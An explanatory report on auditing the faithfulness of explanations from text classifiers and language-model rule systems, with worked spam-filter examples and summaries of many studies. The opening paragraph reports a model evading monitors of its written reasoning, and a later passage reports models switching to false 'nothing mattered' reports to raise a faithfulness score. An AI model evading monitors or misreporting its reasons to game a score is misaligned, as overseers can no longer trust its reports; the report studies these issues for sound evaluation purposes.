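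Results for older models may not hold for newer ones. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra's behaviour from its written reasoning, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI cautioned that its evidence of the model evading monitors came largely from tests that instructed it to do so.

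### Change the reasons the explanation gives

A planted hint tests whether explanations leave things out, but it doesn't show whether the reasons they do give are real. For that, the tester can change each reason in turn. The paragraph about the cruise message gave three: a prize the reader never competed for, a deadline, and no named sender. Suppose the manager edits the message and gets these results:

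| Edit | In the paragraph? | Spam probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.97 |
| Remove "before Friday" | yes | 0.96 |
| Add a sender's name | yes | 0.95 |
| Say that the reader won an office raffle | yes | 0.88 |
| Replace "Click here" with "Write to us" | no | 0.55 |

Two of the three reasons barely matter, and the manager found the most important feature only by changing something the paragraph didn't mention. Such edits have an advantage over deletion, because each one leaves a message that a person might write.

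Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, turn this into a score. They divide the input into factors and have the model rate how much each one influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. The true influence of a factor is the probability that the answer changes when the tester replaces that factor. The score is

1 − the average of (reported influence − measured influence)² over all factors

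In their illustration, a model chooses between two job candidates. It reports influences of 0.1 for the candidates' identity, 0.7 for lateness, 0.9 for the job requirements, 0 for qualifications and 0.3 for the wording of the question. The measured influences, in the same order, are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 1 across the five factors, so the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A model that reported 0.5 for everything would score nearly as high, at 0.75, so this score needs a baseline just as much as comprehensiveness does.

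The measured influence also depends on which replacements are used. In the illustration, changing "White man" to "Asian woman" leaves the answer the same, so identity gets an influence of 0, but another replacement might have changed the answer. Changing one factor at a time also doesn't show how factors combine, the same problem that single deletions had with "click" and "won".

Zhang and colleagues normally use three replacements per factor, so the measured influence can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. They also count only changed answers. Every factor in the table would therefore get an influence of 0 for the cruise message, because even a probability of 0.55 still counts as spam. A tester who can see the probabilities should use them to measure influence instead.

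In their main finding, Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can score higher by reporting that nothing mattered than by reporting honestly. This can happen when the score depends only on the factors checked, and those are mainly the ones the model calls important. Testers may choose factors this way to limit calls to the model, since each check requires another one. In tests of five commercial language models, when the prompt spelled out the score for each kind of report, the models almost always switched between honest reports and reports of no influence, depending on the checking rule. Choosing at least some of the factors without looking at the report fixes the problem.

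A tester who changes only the reasons given in an explanation will not find the reasons it left out. This is true even for an ordinary spam filter, which isn't trained to earn points.

### Ask people to predict the model's answers

People can also test an explanation by checking whether it helps them predict the filter's labels. The tester writes altered versions of a message and asks two groups to predict the labels, one with the explanation and one without it. If the group without the explanation gets 70% right and the group with it gets 60%, the explanation has misled its readers. Tambwekar and colleagues used a similar comparison for the simulated car. Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers have found that models' explanations of themselves can help people predict the models' behaviour, even though the explanations are not always faithful.

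As in tests with trees, some of the messages must have labels that people can't simply guess. The most useful messages are those that would get different labels under the stated reason and a rival reason. For the paragraph about prizes and deadlines, "Click here for the minutes" is one such message.

Better predictions still don't prove that the explanation is faithful. When two words usually appear together, an explanation can name the wrong one and still predict well, like the surrogate tree that tested for "here" instead of "click". The tester has to try each word without the other, for instance with "click below" and "see here".

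### Use a model whose task has a known rule

All these tests would be easier to interpret if the tester already knew the right explanation. This is sometimes possible for highlights, as when Naylor and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with the weights of a logistic regression. For written explanations, researchers can train a language model to imitate a rule they have chosen.

Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, used a random decision tree of depth 7 that assigns a pair of numbers to class 0 or 1. They trained five language models on 2,000 pairs. Given the command "ANSWER", a model was supposed to output only the class, and given "EXPLAIN", it was supposed to write out the comparisons along the path through the tree, followed by the class. The model generated the answer and the explanation without seeing one while producing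 the other.

The explanations ended with the correct class for 97.5% to 99.5% of the 200 test pairs. But the models' own answers were correct only 45% to 52% of the time, no better than chance, and they matched the class in the explanation in only 43.5% to 50.5% of cases. So although the explanations described the tree almost perfectly, they were no use for explaining the models' answers.

This is probably because the model can work out the path when it writes out the comparisons one by one, but not when it answers in one word. If so, the explanation describes a calculation that the model performs while explaining but didn't perform while answering. Checking the explanations only against the tree would miss this, because they match the tree very well.

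Cahlik and colleagues then had the models write a short code for the path first and produce both the answer and the explanation from it. The two matched in at least 99.5% of cases, which is an improvement for a user who wants to understand the model. The explanations were less accurate about the tree, with 71.5% to 87.5% ending in the right class, but when they were wrong, the answer was nearly always wrong in the same way.

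The researchers changed some of the code's entries to test whether the code controlled the output. Nearly all the changes carried over into both the answer and the explanation. This is good evidence that the model used the code, but it doesn't show that the answer followed from the path. The code ends with the class itself, so the model could get the answer by copying the last entry and ignoring the rest.

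The mismatch was smaller on a more natural task, imitating a hand-made tree for approving mortgages. Without the code, answers and explanations matched in 82% to 87.5% of cases, and with it they always matched. Listing a few decisions before the answer therefore seems to help. But all these models were specially trained on a single rule, so the results don't show how well a general-purpose model would explain a spam label.

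### Compare the model's stated rule with its labels

A model can also write its own surrogate by stating a general rule, which the tester can apply to new cases. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave GPT-4 labelled examples of objects that differed in size, colour and shape, and asked it to state the rule behind the labels and then label new objects. The researchers tested the fidelity of each stated rule by converting it into Python code, running it on the new objects and comparing the results with GPT-4's labels.

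Loo and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 34 rules built from "and", "or", "not" and similar operators. Its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time, but its final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 15 of the 34 (44.1%). When the true rule was "circle and blue", for example, GPT-4 ended with "large and blue". They also tried 78 harder rules that compared objects with one another, such as "same color as another object". GPT-4 found the correct rule for none of them, but in a sample of these rules its labels still matched its stated rule 95.5% of the time.

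GPT-4's rules were often wrong about the task but matched its labels. In the decision tree case, the explanations were right about the task but wrong about the model. A tester therefore can't use the correct answer to judge whether an explanation is faithful.

Loo and colleagues think the high agreement suggests that the rule and the labels come from a common representation inside the model. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-4 could read its own rule while it labelled the objects, because the prompt asked for the rule first. Asking for a rule also seems to have changed its behaviour. On the last quarter of the objects, its accuracy on the 34 simpler rules was 98.7% when it only had to give labels and 93.4% when it had to state a rule as well. The 96.3% may therefore not apply to labels that GPT-4 gives without stating a rule.

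The office manager can avoid this problem by collecting the filter's labels first, in separate runs, and prompting the filter for its rule afterwards. If the stated rule is to block "unsolicited offers that ask the reader to act", a few colleagues can apply it to 100 archived messages without seeing the filter's labels. The rule is vaguer than Python code, so they should also record how often they disagree with one another.

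### No test observes the true reasons

A general objection to all of these tests is that they compare inputs with outputs and do not observe what made the model decide. Two filters could respond identically to every edit but work differently inside, and the same explanation would pass the tests for both.

Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that ICE evaluates the model's behaviour, not its internal mechanism, and Zhang and colleagues define influence only relative to the replacements they choose. Young points out that a detector that reads the written reasoning can't determine whether the model relied on the hint internally. Sun's thesis, which also includes a method for testing faithfulness measures, describes explanations as simplified and potentially imprecise approximations of a model's internal workings.

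A test can still refute an explanation. Suppose the explanation is that the filter blocked the cruise message because of the deadline. The manager removes the deadline, and the probability hardly changes. The deadline might still matter, because "click" may keep the probability high by itself. So the manager also removes the deadline from versions without "click" and without the prize. If this makes no difference in any of them, the explanation is wrong about the deadline, whatever is happening inside the model.

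However, refuting an explanation requires fair edits. On sentence pairs, attention highlights for Llama 3.2 did very well when words were deleted but worse than random when words were replaced, and neither result alone would justify a firm verdict. A failure is more convincing if it recurs with several kinds of edit, especially if the edited messages still read like real ones.

A pass is weaker evidence because it covers only the edits that somebody tried. Like a high fidelity figure, it can miss a rare exception. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to describe faithfulness by degree, so rather than call the highlights faithful, the manager could record how often they beat random words on 200 recent messages: in 85% of comparisons when the words were deleted and 80% when they were replaced. A colleague can repeat that measurement, and should whenever the provider changes the model.

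## Testing whether a readable classifier does what its rules say

"Faithful by design" is exactly true when ordinary code runs the rules. The small spam tree tests only for "free", "meeting" and "click", so anyone who runs it on a message sees the path that produced the label. The remaining checks are clerical, such as confirming that the office runs the same version of the tree it showed people.

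When a language model answers the questions, only part of the explanation has this guarantee. Code still turns the answers into a label, but the path doesn't show what led to each answer. The model may have answered yes about the cruise message because the message resembles spam in general, not because it presses the reader to click or pay. A concept bottleneck has the same weakness, because the weighted sum is plain arithmetic but the scores come from a neural network.

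### An audit in five steps

Suppose the office's filter is a tree that asks a language model three questions about each message. The manager can audit it like this:

1. Replay the recorded answers through the tree and confirm that they lead to the label the filter gave.
2. Have people answer the same questions about the same messages without seeing the model's answers or the label.
3. Put each question to the model again, first in the same words and then in different words.
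4. Edit one question or rule and check that only the expected labels change.
5. Read a sample of the messages that matched no rule.

The replay should succeed for every message, so even one mismatch is worth investigating. The manager should also look for answers that the program couldn't interpret. Zhou and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of their models' outputs had this problem, and they count those outputs as errors. A working filter still has to send these messages somewhere, and if the programmer treats anything other than "yes" as "no", the record will contain a "no" that the model never gave.

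### Compare the model's answers with people's

A replay can't detect a wrong answer, so people have to answer the questions too. Suppose they agree with the model on 190 of 200 answers, or 95%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.95, n = 200 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from about 91% to 97%.

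If errors on different questions are independent, all three answers on a path are right 0.95³ = 86% of the time. The ends of the interval give 75% and 92%. The errors are probably not independent, because a confusing message may cause several wrong answers, but this clustering would leave more paths with every answer right, up to 95% if all the errors fell on the same few messages. The lowest possible figure is 85%, when no two errors fall on the same path, so the estimate that assumes independence is close to the worst case.

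Average agreement can be high even when agreement on one question is low. If all ten disagreements concern a question that accounts for 50 of the 200 answers, agreement on that question is only 80%, with an interval from 67% to 89%. The manager should therefore sample answers to each question separately. This matters most for questions deep in the tree. Most emails in ACT's spam trees got their label after one question, so a random sample of emails would contain few answers to the others.

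People also disagree with one another, especially about a vague word like "press". Suppose two colleagues answer the 200 questions separately and agree on 170, or 85%. If each question has a right answer and the two make independent errors at the same rate, each is right about 92% of the time, since 0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 0.85. A perfect model would then agree with either colleague only about 92% of the time, so comparing a model's answers with a colleague's can't distinguish a perfect model from one that makes a few mistakes.

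"Press" may also have no settled meaning in some messages, in which case there is no right answer. The manager could change the question to "Does the message tell the reader to click a link or send money?" and have the colleagues try again. If they now agree with each other, their answers are a useful standard for judging the model.

### Repeat the questions, then change them

Zhou and colleagues used the least random setting for their models where they could, but they warn that outputs may still vary slightly. The manager can measure this variation by asking each of the 200 questions five times. If six questions get inconsistent answers, 3% of the explanations' steps depend partly on chance.

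Next, the manager rewords the question as "Does the message pressure the reader into clicking or paying?", which should leave the answers unchanged. If 20 answers change, far more than the six that varied on repetition, the model is sensitive to wording that shouldn't matter. A negated version, "Is the message free of pressure to click or pay?", should reverse every answer. A model that tends to answer yes to everything will say yes to both versions. Stable answers can still be wrong, because a model that mistakes every link for pressure will probably do so however the manager phrases the question.

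Editing a question tests whether people can control the filter through its rules. Suppose the manager edits the tree's second question to make an exception for links to meeting papers, then reruns that question on 1,000 archived messages and reuses the stored answers to the other questions. If only 60 messages reach the second question, the other 940 labels can't change. If eight of the 60 are messages about meeting papers that the filter had wrongly blocked, those eight labels should change and the other 52 should stay the same. If a ninth changes, the new wording may have affected how the model interprets the rest of the question, or the model may give varying answers for that message even when the wording stays the same.

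This check is much simpler when the model gets one question at a time. EXTC's first stage applies each rule in a separate call, so editing one rule can't change the result of another. If the whole rulebook is in one prompt, any edit can affect how the model applies the other rules, so the manager has to rerun everything.

### Look at what the default label covers

When a rulebook gives a text the default label, no rule supports that choice. (The nearest equivalent in a tree is the leaf a message reaches when every answer is "no".) The default can also cover uncertainty. EXTC's prompt tells the model to abstain if a rule doesn't apply "or you cannot tell", so a hospital patient whose notes are unclear on every rule gets the same prediction, no readmission, as one who clearly meets none of them.

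Suppose 700 of 1,000 messages get the default label "ordinary", and the manager reads 100 of these and finds four that are spam. The estimate for all 700 is 28 missed spam messages, with a Wilson interval of about 11 to 69. The manager should then compare the four with the rules. If a message presses the reader to click and the model failed to detect this, the manager needs a clearer question or a better model. If the message fits none of the rules, the manager needs to add one.

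### Models can state a rule and still break it

A language model that can repeat or explain a rule may not apply it. In an extreme case, models trained by Cahlik and colleagues described a decision tree almost perfectly but answered no better than chance. In tests by Loo and colleagues, GPT-4's labels usually, but not always, followed the rule it had stated.

Rules that contradict what a model learned in training may be especially hard to follow. Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Absurd World* with invented football shoot-outs. Each team took five shots, and a language model had to name the winner from the commentary. In one version a team scored by missing the net, and in another the team with the lowest score won. The counting was no harder than in the ordinary game, so errors on the altered versions would suggest that familiar football rules were interfering.

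Models without built-in step-by-step reasoning got around 90% right on average. They were more likely to fail when the rules were changed, particularly when a team scored by missing and the commentary also swapped the ball and the net. The reasoning models made no mistakes. In the game where misses score, a model that stuck to ordinary scoring would be right only when the teams tied, which happens in about 25% of matches. The results therefore show occasional lapses rather than a general inability to follow unusual rules.

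Albright and colleagues also report that worked examples in the prompt lowered accuracy. This result is hard to interpret because the questions in that test were also harder: they were drawn from the half that models had most often got wrong. Albright and colleagues did not ask the models to state the rules, and they cite earlier work for the claim that models can state rules correctly and then violate them. Most of the models they tested date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones would probably do better on a task this simple.

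A spam filter's rules can also conflict with its model's training. Suppose the office's social committee runs a prize draw, and the manager adds a rule that its announcements are ordinary mail. The model's training text probably contained many prize scams and few honest prize announcements. If the announcements make up 2% of the mail and the filter blocks half of them, its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. An audit should therefore include a separate sample of messages for which the office's rules differ from common practice.

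### How well EXTC's rulebook describes its final model

EXTC's final model is a harder case because it works without the rulebook. Zhou and colleagues say its last training stage is meant to go beyond the rules, so nothing in the design guarantees that the rulebook describes the final model. The rulebook might still describe it, because the model learned from reasoning that the rulebook had guided.

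Zhou and colleagues tested whether the final model does what its rules say by comparing its labels with those of the first stage, which does apply the rules. All figures are percentages of the test texts.

| Task | Agreement after distillation | Agreement of the final model | Rulebook wrong, final model right | Rulebook right, final model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 89.9 | 84.6 | 10.2 | 4.4 |
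| Peer reviews | 89.0 | 89.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| MIMIC | 86.5 | 87.1 | 8.7 | 4.2 |

They conclude that the rulebook describes most of the final model's decisions. This is correct for the labels the model assigns. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, reduced agreement with the rulebook's labels by 5 points on contracts and hardly changed it on the other tasks.

But some of this agreement would occur by chance. Suppose the rulebook and the final model each predict readmission for 22% of the hospital patients, which is the true readmission rate. Their predictions would agree for 66% of patients even if each assigned them at random, so the observed 87.1% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.62.

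The rulebook and the final model also agree often partly because both are usually right. The rulebook mislabeled between 17% and 26% of texts, depending on the task. On contracts, the final model corrected 10.2 percentage points of this error, so it disagreed with the rulebook on at least 39% of the rulebook's mistakes (10.2 ÷ 26). It disagreed on no more than 6% of the labels the rulebook got right (4.4 ÷ 74). The rules therefore predict the final model's labels well where the rules are right, but much less well where they are wrong.

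The comparison also covers only labels, and two classifiers can give the same label for different reasons. In Mahya and Fürnkranz's experiments, JRip's rules closely matched a random forest that JRip had no access to. EXTC needs a similar control. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of the final model without a rulebook at any stage, but they don't report how often its labels match the rulebook's. If it agreed with the rulebook almost as often as the real final model does, the real model's agreement would be weak evidence that the rules had shaped it.

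They also present individual cases in which the final model's written reasoning resembles a rule. Under one rule, a contract that requires the recipient to return or destroy all confidential information contradicts the claim that the recipient may keep some of it, unless the contract expressly allows this. In the chosen case, the final model identified the return-or-destroy clause and gave the right label. A competent lawyer who had never seen the rulebook would reason the same way, so this is weak evidence that the model was following the rule.

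Scores for the quality of the written reasoning also don't show whether the reasoning, or the rulebook, determined the label. On the hospital records, the average rating from a language-model judge rose from 3.58 out of 5 for the plain prompt to 4.31 for the final model. The judge based these ratings on a comparison of the reasoning with separate evidence about each patient's risk factors.

A better test would use texts on which the rulebook gives an odd answer. For example, a tester could find contracts that a rule mislabels because an exception is too broad, then edit them so that the exception no longer applies. If the final model's label changed whenever the rulebook's did, even where a sensible reader would see no reason for the change, that would be good evidence that the model had learned the rule.

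Zhou and colleagues also try to update the rulebook. They collect difficult texts that the final model gets right and the rulebook gets wrong, group the model's reasoning by strategy, and have a language model write new rules. On 108 hospital cases that GPT-4.1 Mini had failed in all four attempts with the old rulebook, the new rules reached a balanced accuracy (the average share correct for each label) of 0.505, compared with 0.437 for a prompt without rules. Random guessing would score 0.5. The new rules therefore did little on the hardest patients, and the result does not show whether they describe the final model better than the old ones did.

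### Concept scores can carry more than their names say

The audit treats an answer as right if it matches a person's, but a concept score can pass that test and still carry information about the label beyond what the concept's name describes. This extra information is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that sorts photographs of celebrities into men and women. The model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the team name helps to identify men.

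*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious example, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept covers that, so the model may encode signs of spread in the aggressiveness score. If so, a doctor who corrects that score changes the recommendation for a reason unrelated to how the tumour looks.

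Suppose a spam filter scores messages from 0 to 1 on "urges quick action", and 40 messages really do urge it. Thirty are spam and ten are from colleagues who need a reply by noon. All 40 get scores above 0.5, so the concept looks perfectly accurate if the manager counts anything above 0.5 as a yes. But the scores are not the same for both groups:

| Score | Spam | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 28 | 2 |
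| Between 0.5 and 0.9 | 2 | 8 |

The score says more about whether a message is spam than about how urgent it is. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure this as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c is the true answer for each concept, ĉ is the model's score and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For these 40 messages, someone who knows only that they urge quick action has 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the label. Someone who also knows which row of the table a message is in has 0.446 bits, so the leakage is about 0.37 bits.

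With many concepts, nobody can calculate leakage from a small table. Makonnen and colleagues instead estimate it by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores, then comparing their errors. They tested the method mainly on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage, and the estimates mostly rose and fell with it. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for real leakage and suggests the estimates are noisy. The method also requires true answers for every concept, which the office would have to collect by hand.

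Debole and colleagues start with the concepts least related to the label. In the spam filter, one might be "mentions the weather". If people's answers about whether each message mentions the weather are useless for identifying spam but the model's scores for that concept identify it well, the scores must contain information about something besides weather. Their measure adds concepts one at a time, from the least to the most relevant, and averages how much higher F1 is with the model's scores than with the true answers. This test also needs true answers, but the manager could begin with a few irrelevant concepts.

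High accuracy on the labels doesn't rule out leakage. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced image concepts with meaningless random combinations of a network's internal numbers, and the resulting classifiers could still reach competitive accuracy. With enough random combinations, a classifier can recover most of the information in the original numbers. This is a reason for caution about text models like CB-LLM, which began with 476 concepts for one dataset. Matching an opaque model's accuracy doesn't show that the concepts' names fit their scores.

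Schmalwasser and colleagues also found that consistent errors in model-supplied concept labels do more damage than random ones, which can cancel out. CB-LLM's correction is consistent in this way because it sets "delicious food" to 0 in every negative training review.

### Yes-or-no answers leak less

If the spam filter rounds its scores to yes or no, all 40 urgent messages get the same answer and the leakage in the table disappears. Yes-or-no answers can still leak information through their errors. Suppose the model answers yes for all 30 spam messages but no for three of the ten urgent messages from colleagues, because those three don't look like spam. The answers are right for 37 of 40 messages, and leakage is 0.16 bits by the same formula, less than half the earlier figure.

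Researchers disagree about whether yes-or-no concepts can leak. Parisini and colleagues state that leakage is impossible by definition if a designer trains the concept predictor separately from the label predictor and passes on only yes or no. Makonnen and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Mahinpei and colleagues that yes-or-no concepts still leak, though more weakly. The second view seems safer for questions that a language model answers. The model may already have learned what spam looks like, so its errors can depend on the label even if nobody trained it on the office's labels.

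For contracts, which have three possible labels, EXTC prompts the model to reach its own conclusion about the label before it checks each rule, and to report that the rule applies only if the rule's label matches that conclusion. A rule could therefore fail to fire on a contract that fits it because the model had already chosen another label. To check for this, an auditor could have people judge whether each rule's trigger and exceptions fit the text, without showing them the label the rule predicts. If the model's errors in applying the rules mostly favour the correct label, some of the classifier's accuracy comes from the model's own judgement rather than the rules.

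### The argument that some leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that designers often need leakage because their lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" is missing from its list. Unless designers can add every missing concept, they must choose between an inaccurate model and one that gets some information from outside the list.

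He calls leakage benign if the extra numbers contain all the information about the label that the named concepts lack, and if the information about each named concept stays in the part of the model that changes when a person corrects that concept. To encourage this, he penalizes the model during training for predicting the wrong label when it receives the true values of all its concepts.

In one experiment, a model that identified bird species from 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model that used only the concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. On average, they shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts for each species, about as many as two separately trained models without leakage did.

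This is a good argument against treating all leakage as a defect, although the evidence comes from images, but it is less convincing as a defence of the explanations. A gain of almost 26 points came from unnamed numbers, and 500 small weights can add up to a large effect even if the five largest weights belong to named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a model limited to an incomplete list can't explain more. That may satisfy an office that wants accurate labels and a way to correct them, but a manager who has to tell a sender exactly why the filter blocked a message would need to know how much of the score came from the unnamed part.

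*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, argues that corrections are less safe than the argument suggests. It proves that correcting a concept can make predictions much worse even when the second condition holds exactly and the first is arbitrarily close to holding. The proof does not show that such cases are common, but in experiments, training with all the true concepts did not reliably prevent harm when people corrected only some of them.

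Partial corrections can cause trouble even without leakage. Take the earlier concept formula for spam:

score = −1.6 + 2.0 × (promises a prize) + 1.5 × (urges quick action) − 2.5 × (refers to an earlier exchange)

Suppose a spam message promises a prize but doesn't urge quick action or refer to an earlier exchange. The model wrongly scores it 0.3 for the prize and 0.9 for urgency, and correctly scores it 0 for the earlier exchange. The two errors offset each other, so the total is +0.35 and the filter correctly labels the message as spam. If the manager corrects only the urgency score, the total falls to −1.0 and the filter lets the message through. Correcting the prize score as well raises the total to +0.4 and restores the spam label.

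Verghese and colleagues add a training penalty for corrections that increase the error along the way. The penalty made such increases rarer and smaller but did not eliminate them. An office that lets people override concept scores should therefore first try single corrections on archived messages and count how many right labels become wrong.

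## Comparing the two routes on accuracy, cost and use

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should stop explaining opaque models when the stakes are high and build readable ones instead. The argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that matched the model completely could do the model's job, so nobody would need the model.
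2. An explanation that falls short of this is wrong about some inputs.
3. Nobody should rest a high-stakes decision on an explanation that may be wrong about the case at hand.
4. Readable models often lose little accuracy, so designers can usually avoid the problem.

### An incomplete explanation need not be false

The claim that an imperfect explanation is wrong somewhere fits surrogates well. A tree that agrees with the spam filter on 90% of messages misdescribes the filter's behavior on the other 10%. A program can catch those cases by running both models and withholding the explanation when their labels differ, but it will miss cases where the labels agree for different reasons, as with the tree that tested for "here" when the filter responded to "click".

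The claim fits word highlights less well. A highlight reports a measurement, such as that removing "click" lowers the spam probability from 0.97 to 0.58. This is true, though it leaves out most of what the filter does. It misleads only if the reader takes it to mean more, for example that any message without "click" will get through. A reason written by the model may itself be false, because it makes a claim about a cause, such as that the model blocked the message because of the deadline.

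An incomplete explanation can also be enough to find a fault. LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on header words, and an engineer can start repairs from one such discovery. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues, who found that organisations often use explanations only for internal troubleshooting and don't show them to users. Even an unreliable method can be useful for troubleshooting, because the engineer can test each suspected fault. Rudin's third step is convincing for a patient or a defendant, who needs the explanation of one particular decision to be right and usually has no way to test it.

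Rudin also proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect lives without proving that no readable model has similar accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* restates this rule and predicts that it would nearly end the use of opaque models for such decisions.

The proof would be extremely hard to give for text. A two-level tree has three tests, so a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10¹² ways to choose the words. Naylor and colleagues tried several programs that search for the best possible tree or rule list on their hospital notes. Three could not finish with reasonable time or computing resources. A fourth reached its one-hour limit and returned a tree that predicted deaths barely better than chance. These failures don't prove that no good small tree exists, so under Rudin's rule a hospital could hardly ever justify an opaque model for its notes, however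 large the model's measured advantage.

### How much accuracy readable text classifiers give up

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and measuring how much a complex one improves on it. It cites Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on the public UCI datasets. Most of those datasets are tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or income. Text has no such columns, and word counts are a poor substitute when the label depends on meaning.

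Grari and colleagues compared ACT, the tree of plain-language questions, with three opaque classifiers: XGBoost, BERT and RoBERTa. They trained BERT and RoBERTa further on each dataset. Their XGBoost model adds up the outputs of up to 200 small trees, which take tf-idf weights as input. All figures in the table are accuracies in per cent, and "word rules" is the better of the tf-idf tree and RuleFit.

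| Dataset | Word rules | XGBoost | BERT | RoBERTa | ACT, average | ACT with GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAGNO | 80.2 | 83.0 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 72.8 | 82.3 |
| SPAM | 97.0 | 96.3 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| JAILBREAK | 96.8 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 99.6 | 93.4 | 98.8 |
| BANKCHURN | 63.2 | 56.7 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| IMDB | 75.2 | 76.2 | 90.2 | 92.7 | 95.1 | 96.3 |

The word rules average 82.5% over the five datasets and XGBoost 81.8%. So when both work from word weights, the readable classifier is no less accurate, as Rudin would expect. BERT and RoBERTa average 90.0% and 90.7%. Most of the loss seems to come from reducing a text to word weights, since XGBoost is opaque and loses about as much.

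Four of the datasets have equal numbers of each label, so guessing would be 50% accurate. On spam, the word rules achieve 95% of the best BERT-type model's improvement over guessing, compared with 75% on DIAGNO and only 59% on the bank customers and the film reviews. Hand's 90% therefore does not hold for text in general.

ACT with GPT-4.1 Mini does much better. It is within a point of the best opaque model on SPAM and JAILBREAK and ahead on IMDB. It trails BERT by 8 points on DIAGNO and RoBERTa by 22 of 600 test texts on BANKCHURN, though the BANKCHURN gap could be chance. With the full GPT-4.1, a three-level tree reached 72.5% on BANKCHURN, level with RoBERTa. Grari and colleagues call ACT competitive with the opaque models. That is fair for the GPT-4.1 Mini version but not for the average over their four language models, which beats BERT only on IMDB.

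ACT's lead over RoBERTa on IMDB probably comes from the model that answers its questions, since GPT-4.1 Mini scored 95.7% on the same reviews with a plain step-by-step prompt. So the result also doesn't show that a readable classifier can beat an opaque one of equal strength. On these datasets, a fully readable classifier loses accuracy when the task depends on meaning, and the one that keeps most of the accuracy relies on an opaque model.

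More training data can make simple classifiers considerably more accurate. Suvanto (2025), in *Enhancing glass-box methods for part-of-speech tagging and text classification*, trained a classifier that adds up weights for single words, word pairs and word triples. With 20,000 film reviews for training, it classified 89.5% of the test reviews correctly. Combining its weights with others learned from 20 million Rotten Tomatoes reviews raised this to 92.5%. The neural methods in the comparison scored between 86.0% and 96.5%. Suvanto warns that large language models may have seen such test texts in training.

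Results on the hospital notes were similar. Naylor and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Their logistic regression, which also adds up word weights, scored 81.1%, the same as a published result for BERT. BigBird, a language model that can read longer texts, scored 83.6%. The set of 50 rules scored only 73.5%.

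In both studies, the simple model that came close to the opaque ones in accuracy was a long sum of weights, which is readable only in a limited sense. For example, one sentence from Suvanto's reviews has 16 words and punctuation marks, which make 45 single items, pairs and triples, each of which can have its own weight. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calls a model decomposable if people can analyse its components one by one. Suvanto's classifier fits that definition, but hardly anyone could work out a label by hand.

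Lipton argues that linear models can lose their transparency, just as trees do when they grow large and rule lists do when they grow long. Linear models stop being simulatable when they have very many features, and stop being decomposable when those features are heavily engineered. He adds that they often need engineered features to match a neural network. A fair comparison would therefore report a readable classifier's accuracy at a size its readers can handle.

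A separate question is whether to learn readable rules from correct labels or from an opaque model's outputs. The accuracies that Mahya and Fürnkranz report favour JRip's directly learned rules over the rules fitted to a random forest, by margins that vary a good deal:

| Dataset | JRip (%) | Rules fitted to the forest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 83.9 | 76.2 |
| German credit | 71.2 | 70.0 |
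| Health survey | 82.3 | 78.8 |
| Reoffending | 78.2 | 75.6 |

JRip had more training data and also produced a longer census rule set, with 28 rules compared with 10. A fitted set of 26 rules did slightly worse than the one with 10, so length alone doesn't explain the gap.

Mahya and Fürnkranz don't report the forest's accuracy, so these results don't show how much accuracy the rules lose. On the census data, the forest can be at most 4.3 percentage points more accurate than JRip, since their predictions differed on only 4.3% of cases. On German credit their predictions differed on 19.1%, so the loss could be large.

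The same study compared two methods that explain predictions with feature weights. Mahya and Fürnkranz write that the directly trained model had higher accuracy and fidelity on every dataset, but their figures contain two exceptions out of twelve comparisons: accuracy on credit card fraud and fidelity on bank marketing.

### What labels and explanations cost to run

The table counts how many times a program has to run a language model for one message, which is a rough measure of cost.

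| Method | Runs for the label | Extra runs for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in ordinary code | 0 | 0 |
| Three-level tree of questions | 1 to 3 | 0 |
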